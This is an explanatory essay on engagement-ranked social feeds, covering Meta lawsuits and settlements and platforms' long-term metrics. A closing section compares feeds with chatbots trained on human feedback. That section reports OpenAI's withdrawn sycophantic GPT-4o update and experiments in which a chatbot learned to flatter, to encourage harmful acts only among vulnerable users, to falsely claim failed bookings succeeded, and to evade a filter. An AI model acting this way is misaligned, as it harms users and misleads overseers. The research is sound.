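| Payment | $375 million in penalties and a $567 million fund | $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if rivals accept similar terms |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day by default, with nighttime limits |
| Ranking | No change | Optional chronological home feed for teenagers |
| Autoplay | No change | Off by default |
| Infinite scroll | No change | No change |
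| Oversight | Court supervision | Independent auditor |

Biedscheid thought legislators or the executive branch should regulate features that the whole industry uses. He worried that changing infinite scroll and autoplay on Meta's platforms alone could put the company at an unreasonable disadvantage, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. A settlement avoids some of these difficulties because the company agrees to the terms. Critics quoted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) argue that the states obtained changes that a court or legislature could not constitutionally have imposed.

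Neither remedy requires Meta to change which responses it predicts or how its value model weights them. A time limit reduces a teenager's time on an engagement-ranked feed, but Meta can still rank the feed as before. New Mexico's limit averages three hours a day. The London cohort study found a clear association between use above that level and later symptoms, but this does not show that a three-hour limit would prevent them.

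The chronological option removes the engagement signal only for teenagers who choose it, and only on the home feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that few people change default settings. She would have preferred to let users build a feed from topics and people they select. The experiments on X also give little reason to expect a large benefit within weeks, because switching to a chronological feed there had no clear effect on wellbeing.

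The auditor could eventually provide better evidence, with access to Meta's raw data, staff and internal documents. However, its recommendations are not binding, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The condition about rivals is also useful, because people who left Instagram in the deactivation trials spent the freed time on other apps. Rules for one company might therefore send teenagers to another feed.

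In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design violated the Digital Services Act, citing its personalized recommender system, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

### Whether the verdicts outran the science

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that the evidence does not support treating Instagram like cigarettes. He cites Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious harm to their lives. She thinks it is the wrong word for the vast majority of users. Researchers who doubt that social media causes true dependency point out that the studies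 rely on self-reports and that nobody has replicated some of the findings.

Meta made a related argument in court, saying that its statements could not be false because the main diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this. The American manual dates from 2013, and Meta had denied that its products were addictive without referring to a diagnosis. A jury could reasonably take those denials to mean that the platforms were not designed to make teenagers use them compulsively and to their detriment. The courts can therefore accept a looser meaning of "addictive" than many psychologists would.

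Nesi argues that reserving the word for the people it fits strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. Even a small share of users can be a very large group. When asked about the 3.1% figure, Zuckerberg testified that "3 percent of billions of people is a lot of people".

A small average effect also doesn't rule out serious harm to some people. Leaving Facebook for five extra weeks improved mood by an average of 0.060 standard deviations. If the entire benefit went to the 12.5% of people with problematic use, each of them would gain 0.48 standard deviations, more than the average psychological treatment achieves. The trial didn't show that the benefit was concentrated this way, and it found no clear difference between heavy and light users.

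The critics have a better case against claims about whole populations, such as Biedscheid's conclusion about New Mexico's youth mental health crisis, than against findings about one user. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges suggested that social media caused a quarter of the rise in severe depression, which could reasonably count as a substantial contribution. But that estimate comes mainly from a site that did not yet have a feed, so it provides little support for blaming engagement ranking.

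### The limits of documents and verdicts

Lawyers for the school districts chose the quotations in their brief to win an argument, and often cut them to a sentence or less. In one quoted chat, a Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug". This shows that someone at the company was alarmed, but not that the comparison was right. In Meta's survey of mental health clinicians, 85% of those in the United States thought social media could be addictive, but clinicians mostly see people who are already struggling.

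Even a large, representative survey can mislead when lawyers quote only part of it. In one Meta survey, a fifth of teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Readers can't tell whether the overall effect was good or bad without knowing what share said it made them feel better. The underlying documents were not public when the districts filed their brief. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers rejected commercial confidentiality alone as a reason to keep the documents cited in her order sealed, which should make it easier to check some quotations in context.

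The companies' choices can also bias the record in the other direction. Meta stopped Project Mercury before running the full experiment, so neither side can cite a final result. In 2023, an employee objected to a catchy acronym for a study of teenagers because it would sound "more interesting when/if it leaks". Staff who expect leaks may avoid some questions or write down less of what they find.

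The Los Angeles verdict does not show how common the harm is, because a jury's task is to decide what happened to the plaintiff. A jury could correctly find a company liable for seriously harming one teenager whether its feed did so to one in 50 of its teenage users or one in 5,000. In a country with 20 million teenage users, the first rate would mean 400,000 injured teenagers and the second 4,000.

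## Metrics meant to capture long-term value

The American verdicts and settlements leave Meta free to decide which user responses its ranking system predicts. A company that wanted its feed to benefit people over months would need to measure whether it did, and to get the results early enough to train a model on them. Some platforms ask users directly. Others predict later outcomes from early behavior, or train the recommender on rewards that take days or weeks to arrive.

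### Asking users about single posts

An item-level survey asks a user about one item. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked viewers what they thought of a video. Platforms usually survey a small random sample of users. Cunningham and colleagues see this as an advantage because a small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, while a random sample also reaches people who rarely do either.

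The survey sample is too small to rank everyone's feed, so the platform trains a model on the answers it gets. The model uses information about the post, the viewer and the viewer's behavior to predict how other people would have answered. The value model can then weight this prediction alongside the predicted likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

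One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. This accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, so the model will often be wrong about a particular post. It can still improve a feed because the platform has many posts to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve and the platform picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, that post's actual rating will average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for a perfect predictor.

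Users also answer differently depending on whether a platform asks "Do you like this post?" or "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is so easy to satisfy that it hardly separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other models did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this relationship.

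*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those viewers respond, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. In ordinary training, data on clicks and watch time would outweigh these answers, so the researchers added a small module that learns only from the questionnaires. An extra training term then pushes the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't.

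In a one-week test of the system in two settings, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and seven-day retention rose by about 0.04% in both. Time in the app rose by 0.40% and 0.34%.

The survey question appears during the video, once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it. Li and colleagues chose this timing to capture the immediate experience. An answer can show that a viewer is bored by a video they haven't skipped, but not that they later regret spending the evening watching. Some platforms instead ask about the last session when the user next opens the app, which leaves time for regret but misses people who have quit.

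### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking was meant to favor posts that started exchanges with friends and family over posts that people scrolled past or watched passively. It gave more weight to predicted interactions, including comments and shares. There was a reasonable case for this, since platforms generally find that actions requiring effort, such as comments, better predict retention.

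The measured benefits were small. In a 2018 test against a holdout group, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, which would be an increase from 20% of users to about 20.1%, for example. A Facebook document from 2019 reported insignificant or barely significant effects on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who were important to the user, which is close to what the change was supposed to improve. The survey of 100,000 people described earlier found no difference in general wellbeing after six months.

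Other internal analyses suggested that engagement was a poor guide to quality. In 2019, Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on its own scale. In 2020, it found that users were more likely to rate posts with very high reach "bad for the world" than the average post, and less likely to rate them "good for the world". Several platforms told the workshop that the conflict between engagement and quality was especially strong for political and health content and for shares, particularly when a post had passed through a long chain of people.

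Divisive posts do well on these signals. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. A formula that rewards comments and shares will tend to move such posts up, as it did with the election post in the earlier example. But these analyses compared different posts, not Facebook before and after the change, so they can't show how much divisive content the 2018 formula added. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares but kept those signals for other subjects.

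### Hidden likes and unused controls

Instagram also tested hiding the number of likes on posts. In an internal study, this reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general measures of wellbeing. One workshop participant summarized this kind of result as "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can measurably reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but it will struggle to show that this made the teenagers happier overall.

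When Instagram users had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did. When Instagram hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were similar, about a third of users went along with whichever setting they were given. Low use of an optional control therefore doesn't mean that few people would accept it as the default. But the other 65% must have turned the counts back on, so low use doesn't mean that everyone secretly wants the alternative either.

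On most platforms, no more than a few percent of people use ranking controls other than following accounts. Young users told Meta's researchers that trying to change their notification settings was "overwhelming". One platform found that prompts and more visible buttons could raise the use of controls up to tenfold.

Even if few people use a feedback control, their responses can improve the feed for everyone else. In 2022, Facebook used taps on the "X" in the corner of posts to help train a model that predicts dislike. Although people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, adding the model to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Organized groups could use such buttons against posts they oppose, so some platforms limit the weight of any one person's reports.

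### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Surveys and controls still capture what people feel soon after seeing an item. Statisticians handle the delay with surrogate metrics, which are measured early to predict a later outcome. A medical trial, for example, may track cholesterol because heart disease takes years to develop.

Platforms often combine several early measures into a surrogate index. They use historical data to learn how the early measures relate to the late outcome, then apply that relationship to a new experiment:

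index(S, X) = average late outcome among past users with early measures S and background X

estimated late effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

Suppose that in past data, each extra day of use in the first two weeks goes with 1.5 extra days of use in the sixth month. A new ranking raises average use in the first two weeks from 8.0 to 8.2 days. The index then predicts a gain of 0.3 days in the sixth month, and the company can decide five months early.

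The prediction is valid only if the change affects the late outcome entirely through the early measures, an assumption called surrogacy. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) formalizes this as the condition that, once we know S and X, a user's group gives no further information about the late outcome. The index also requires comparability, which means the link between early and late measures is the same in the new experiment as in the historical data.

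If the extra visits in the example came from a daily notification, surrogacy could easily fail. Some people would get annoyed and turn notifications off in the third month, which the count of early visits would not capture. The late gain could be zero or negative even though the index predicted 0.3 days. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar example from a workshop participant. A team notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but the reason it used to predict day-60 activity no longer applies.

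*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) notes that surrogacy becomes easier to defend as the index includes more early measures, since together they may carry more of the effect. But adding measures does not remove common causes of early and later use. People with plenty of free time, for example, use an app more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so an index built from ordinary usage data will exaggerate the effect of an extra visit. When researchers compared several statistical methods based on such data with the randomized result of Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, the methods were often biased and sometimes predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

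Other tests have been more encouraging. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index that used more than a month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) details the 95% agreement at Netflix mentioned earlier. It compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results for 1,098 versions of the service. Of the versions Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% were statistically significant improvements at day 63, and these made up 65% of all such improvements.

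These figures are compatible because most product changes make little difference. If 105 of the 1,098 versions were real improvements, the index would correctly identify 68, miss 37 and wrongly count 18 others as improvements. Those 55 errors would still leave 95% agreement, even though the index missed about a third of the real improvements.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash that both surrogacy and comparability can fail. One reason surrogacy fails is that a product change usually stays in place after the early measurement and keeps affecting people in ways the early data can't include. This applies to almost any change to a feed.

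Their alternative treats each past experiment as a single data point. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55, it finds past experiments whose effects over the first 20 days were similar and fits a line relating their early effects to their late ones. The method doesn't require the whole effect to pass through the early measures, but it does require many completed long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough.

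Chance differences between groups can mislead researchers who use past experiments to learn how early effects relate to late ones. If one group happens to contain more heavy users, its early and late numbers will both be high, and the two effects will seem connected even if the product change did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

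All these examples predict use, revenue or other business results. In principle, a company could build an index for wellbeing, since Meta has already matched people's answers about problematic use with a month of their activity. The index might include passive late-night use as an early measure. But an index based on correlations between survey answers and activity would have the same reverse-causation problem as the cohort studies of teenagers. To find out which early signs really predict a harm, the company would need long experiments that ask participants about their wellbeing.

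### Training on rewards that arrive late

A surrogate index helps a company decide whether to ship a change. Some companies go further and put long-term measures into the recommender's own training. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how Spotify did this for podcasts. It scores a show that is new to the listener as follows:

score = chance of trying the show × expected days of listening to it over the next 60 days

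If a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would then listen on 3 days, the show scores 0.30. A history series that the listener has a 5% chance of trying, and would then listen to on 9 days, scores 0.45 and ranks higher. A system based on clicks would rank the interview show first.

Spotify has to wait 60 days to learn how often people return to a new show. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait by using each day's listening as it comes in. It uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. The algorithm starts with the link between early and later listening found in data from earlier shows. If people keep coming back to a new show during its first week, the algorithm immediately raises its 60-day estimate, though the estimate remains uncertain until more data arrive.

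In simulations, when the researchers withheld what the algorithm had learned from earlier shows, it lost this advantage and did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. Early listening is informative only if new shows behave somewhat like old ones, which is a form of the comparability assumption.

Spotify tested the method for two months against the earlier version, which also used 60-day listening data but had to wait for it. For recently released shows, each recommendation displayed led to over 50% more days of listening over the next 60 days. Across all shows, the increase was 7%, while the number of new shows people tried per recommendation fell slightly. A company judging the change only by first listens might have rejected it. The gain counts only listening to the recommended podcast, so it doesn't show whether people listened more in total or were happier with how they spent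 their time.

Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to bring people back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses the value model's weights itself. Each time a user needs more videos, the system sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each of eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and follows, and shows the six videos with the highest scores. When the user leaves, it measures how long they take to return. It learns to choose weights that shorten this gap over many sessions, with each later session counting 5% less than the one before.

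Because such feedback is slow and noisy, the system also learns from immediate watch time and interactions. It has separate versions for very active and less active users, since frequent visitors would otherwise dominate the training. Compared with Kuaishou's previous method for setting weights, it increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% after 100 days, and daily users by 0.2%.

Netflix concluded that it couldn't simply train on whether members renew their subscriptions. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a proxy reward that combines actions such as playing a series, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Someone may take weeks to finish a series, so Netflix uses a second model to predict the missing actions from what the member has done so far and updates the recommender without waiting.

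Netflix often found that a better model earned higher proxy rewards but produced flat or negative results in experiments with members. When this happens, it revises the reward and tries again. A flaw in the reward may not matter until a model is good enough at maximizing that reward.

Netflix has kept this approach with newer technology. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model, which reads a member's viewing history as text. Training gives more weight to examples with higher rewards, which are meant to reflect long-term satisfaction and business goals. In a large experiment, the ranker did better than the existing system. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* describes similar work at Google, where researchers looked for behaviors that predicted more frequent visits five months later and used those behaviors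 as rewards.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest has trained its recommender to predict whether people will come back to an item. Kuaishou also reports gains from *SWIM* (2026), which scores whole lists of videos using session data, and from *ConAlign* (2026), which tries to recover interests that the usual training neglects.

| Platform and source | What changed | Length of test | Return visits or active users | Time in the app |
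|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Rewarded a quicker return | Over 100 days | Daily users +0.2% | Not reported |
| Kuaishou, Li and colleagues | Learned from satisfaction questionnaires | 7 days | 7-day retention +0.04% | +0.34% and +0.40% |
| Kuaishou, *SWIM* | Scored whole lists of videos | 7 days | 7-day retention +0.05% | +0.35% |
| Kuaishou, *ConAlign* | Recovered neglected interests | Not reported | Daily users +0.07% | Not reported |
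| Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Predicted returns to an item | 2 months | Active users +0.1% | Not reported |

Small percentage increases add up to a lot of time on services this large. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of over two hours a day in the app. A 0.35% increase in that time adds about 25 seconds a day per person, or 2.8 million hours a day in total.

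### Retention can rise because of compulsion

It is harder to say whether those 2.8 million hours are good for anyone. A person who starts checking an app ten times a day instead of five has shorter gaps between sessions, and Kuaishou's system gets the same reward whether they enjoy the app more or have developed a habit they dislike. The Meta data scientist raised this objection to optimizing for sessions.

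Measuring use over a longer period doesn't distinguish people who value a platform from people who feel unable to leave it. Even a surrogate index that predicted daily use six months ahead without error would count both groups as successes. Platforms have commercial reasons to care about use six months from now, so a long-term business goal may not reflect concern for users.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Netflix researchers Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate that recommending titles by popularity alone would reduce viewing by 12%. They use viewing and variety as proxies for the recommender's value to the company. They expect higher retention to benefit viewers too, but decline to make precise claims about this because different reasons for staying would affect viewers' welfare differently.

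Defenders of these metrics can reply that the things people value are often the things that keep them coming back. YouTube and Facebook found that filtering out low-quality content eventually increased use. Kuaishou's use of questionnaires raised both reported satisfaction and retention. Optimizing for retention may therefore remove a good deal of clickbait and annoyance, even if the company cares only about revenue.

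Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, offer more direct evidence because in their experiments retention rose while time in the app mostly fell. They worked with a Chinese video service that had counted every click as a sign of interest. They changed the system so that a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. The other clicks counted as a lack of interest in two of the four test groups and as weak interest in the other two. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for a week.

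| Treatment of short views | Average change in next-day retention | Average change in time in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Lack of interest, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The results varied widely from day to day. In group 3, the difference in retention ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%. Retention was higher than in the control groups on 21 of the 28 days, so the pattern is more convincing than any single average. The researchers think the system removed time that people had wasted on videos they didn't want. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they were more satisfied, and they note that people may return to a service out of habit or compulsion.

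Companies are also more likely to launch and publish changes that improve all their metrics. If Kuaishou had found a ranking that made people more satisfied but less likely to open the app, it would have had less reason to adopt it or write a paper about it. The published successes show that satisfaction and retention can rise together, but not how often they do. They are also weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to choose between them.

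A measure that doesn't depend on use could help reveal such conflicts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) suggests outside surveys that ask people whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control over it. The late-night viewer from the first section might answer yes to both, even if their retention is perfect.

Another possibility is to rate the videos themselves. For *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored about 150,000 short videos on how much they encourage understanding and reasoning. They tested 13 recommenders and found that the recommended videos were about as deep as a random selection. This suggests that the pool was already shallow and the recommenders did little to change that, although the researchers interpret the result as a preference for shallow content. The score comes mainly from captions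 and transcripts, and nobody has shown that people feel better after watching videos with higher scores.

### The Georgetown proposals

The Georgetown expert group's guide would make companies disclose more of this evidence. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms continuously run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent party audit them. The group also wants companies to publish their ranking weights and team metrics. Minors would by default get a feed designed for long-term value, or a non-personalized one if the platform didn't know enough about what that value was.

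Much of the public evidence on Facebook's experiments comes from leaked documents, so regularly publishing experimental results would be a large improvement. A year-long experiment can detect many of the reversals that a two-week test misses. Sigerson and colleagues, many of whom work for platforms, agree that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking surrogate metrics. They also describe drawbacks, including having to maintain old versions of the software and withhold improvements from some users.

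Publishing the metrics a company uses to judge its teams may be more useful than publishing its ranking weights. X's weights changed within months, and readers misunderstood them almost immediately. If a company says it values wellbeing but judges its teams by the number of sessions, outsiders could easily understand the mismatch.

The main weakness is that the group lets each platform decide how to measure long-term value. The institute defines it in terms of people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences and says that predictions of it need support from stated preferences. It considers user controls the best evidence where available, but few people use them. It also accepts followed accounts as a possible indicator. In the experiment on X, though, the algorithm led people to follow new political accounts, so follows partly reflect earlier recommendations.

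A non-personalized default for minors also involves a trade-off. When Facebook and Instagram moved people to mostly chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. A non-personalized feed could avoid some of this increase by keeping its quality filters.

A holdout group that misses a year of product changes still has last year's engagement-ranked feed, so the experiment could miss a harm common to both versions, as Facebook's 2018 survey could. The proposal would be more informative if it also required the years-long comparison with a chronological feed suggested earlier, with surveys that included people who had stopped using the service.

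## What the case shows about AI trained on immediate approval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also learn from people's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model resembles the models that platforms train on item-level surveys, but it shapes what the chatbot writes instead of adding one term to a ranking formula.

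Some researchers expect human feedback to keep AI systems behaving as intended even as the systems become more capable than the people judging them. Others cite recommender feeds as an example of what goes wrong when software learns from immediate approval.

### Judging an answer and judging its consequences

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) defended OpenAI's reliance on human feedback partly on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". Spectators can tell who is winning a chess game without being able to play as well, and shoppers can compare two phones without being able to build either. Most computer scientists believe that many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. If the principle holds widely, people can supervise a system that does work they couldn't do themselves, especially if other AI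 systems help them look for flaws.

Leike gives the example of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Some of that agreement is luck, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time.

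In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge goes further, expecting the ability to judge outcomes to hold up in new situations better than the ability to bring them about. Millidge notes that reward models are often small additions to a much larger model and need little training, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. A cautious system can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad, whereas a system that has to get things done must handle uncertainty much more precisely.

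But people rate a chatbot's answer without seeing its outcome. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can tell at once if the advice is clear and kind. To judge whether it is good, they would have to forecast the next year of their life, which may be as hard as giving the advice. Checking a proof requires no such forecast. The NeurIPS figure has the same limitation, because it shows that reviewers agreed at the time, not that they chose the papers that turned out to matter.

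Leike discusses similar cases, such as nutritional supplements. He notes that low-quality products often flood markets where buyers can't easily judge what they are getting. He also considers a drug designed by an AI system that can't explain how the drug works. Human trials might miss very slow side effects, so human feedback would not be enough to supervise the system. His own, narrower plan was to train AI systems to do safety research, which he thought people could supervise without waiting for long-term real-world outcomes. The objection therefore applies more to chatbots that give advice and companionship than to systems whose finished work experts can check.

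In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon described feeds as a version of this problem that companies have already deployed. Feeds optimize what is easy to measure, which Vendrov and Nixon considered only weakly related to what users care about. They proposed testing AI safety ideas on feeds, which have billions of users and let researchers see quickly whether an idea works. They estimated that people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually to badly aligned feeds, assuming a 1% loss of wellbeing over about 100 million years of total viewing time. In a 2021 update, they accepted that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they thought their main argument did not depend on it.

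### How far the comparison with feeds holds

Feeds and chatbots both adapt to responses that people give within seconds or minutes, so delayed harms that are missing from a feed's training data could be missing from a chatbot's too. Fixing the system later may not undo the effects. On X, people kept following political accounts they had found through the algorithm, and someone might similarly keep a belief that a chatbot had encouraged.

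Companies also use short randomized tests on users to choose between versions of a chatbot, much as platforms do to choose between rankings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this implicitly optimizes chatbots for retention. This could happen even if retention played no part in training, as in the experiments with hidden incentives.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A click is a behavior, while RLHF usually relies on judgments, and people may click on things they would not endorse. Twitter users surveyed by researchers wanted fewer political tweets like the ones the algorithm had chosen, and Facebook users told the company that they disliked some of what they engaged with. These users could evaluate their feeds well enough, but the ranking gave their evaluations too little weight. This supports Leike's principle more than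 it undermines it.

Longer tests also detected some of the harms, such as the eventual fall in activity after Facebook removed quality filters. The platforms earned money from the time people spent on them, so they had a reason to keep using a signal they knew was flawed. Chatbot companies have somewhat different incentives. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that more use raises OpenAI's costs, although wide use is also ChatGPT's biggest advantage.

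| | Feed | Chatbot trained on paid raters | Chatbot trained on its users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Mostly clicks, watch time and comments | Deliberate comparisons of answers | Thumbs up or down on an answer |
| What the system can vary | Which existing items to show | Every word of the answer | Every word of the answer |
| What it knows about the person giving feedback | Often years of behavior | Usually nothing | The conversation, and sometimes earlier ones |
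| Who experiences the later consequences | The same person | Usually someone else | The same person |

A chatbot could be at greater risk than a feed for two reasons. It can write a new answer to suit each user, while a feed can only choose from existing items. Also, the paid raters who score its answers never learn what happened to the people who followed the advice, while a feed's users may at least get frustrated and leave.

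### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users or flatter them when they didn't deserve it. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

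OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

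The weights matter here for the same reason as in a feed's value model. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, training favors the honest answer as long as the thumbs signal has a weight below 0.5. Above that, it favors the flattering answer, even though the scores are the same.

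OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the users who tried it in small randomized tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

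This episode is the closest parallel between chatbots and feeds, since a short test of what users liked favored a version that the company withdrew within days. It is a poor example of delayed harm, though, because the problem was obvious by the first weekend and some people had sensed it before launch. Human judgment worked better than the approval data. Milder flattery might have alarmed no one and lasted much longer.

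The episode also can't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI still thinks the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

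After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests looked good. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company is improving its measures of long-term usefulness and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But the company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, a measure with the same weakness as retention on feeds. It also introduced reminders to take a break, which can increase long-run use in the predator-and-prey model of feeds.

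### Learning to exploit a few users

Because experimenters can't ethically let a chatbot learn to manipulate troubled people, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small version of Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback, had it talk to more users, and repeated the cycle.

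In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of answers that supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to raise doubts about the trip.

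Most people presumably would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding this. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Even such a small group can affect training. If encouragement raises approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 40% to 90%, average approval rises by 1 percentage point. Nobody else gets a worse answer, so no loss of approval elsewhere offsets the gain. The behavior would also be easy to overlook. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding none from the vulnerable group, and the chatbot scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it did before training.

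The researchers then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

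Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that harmful answers would earn approval. Their experiments show that ordinary training can find and exploit such feedback, but they do not measure how many real people would give it or test a long delay. The researchers list users' short-sightedness among the reasons for bad feedback, but their main experiments used conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not clearly make the behavior worse. The researchers also note that paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answers.

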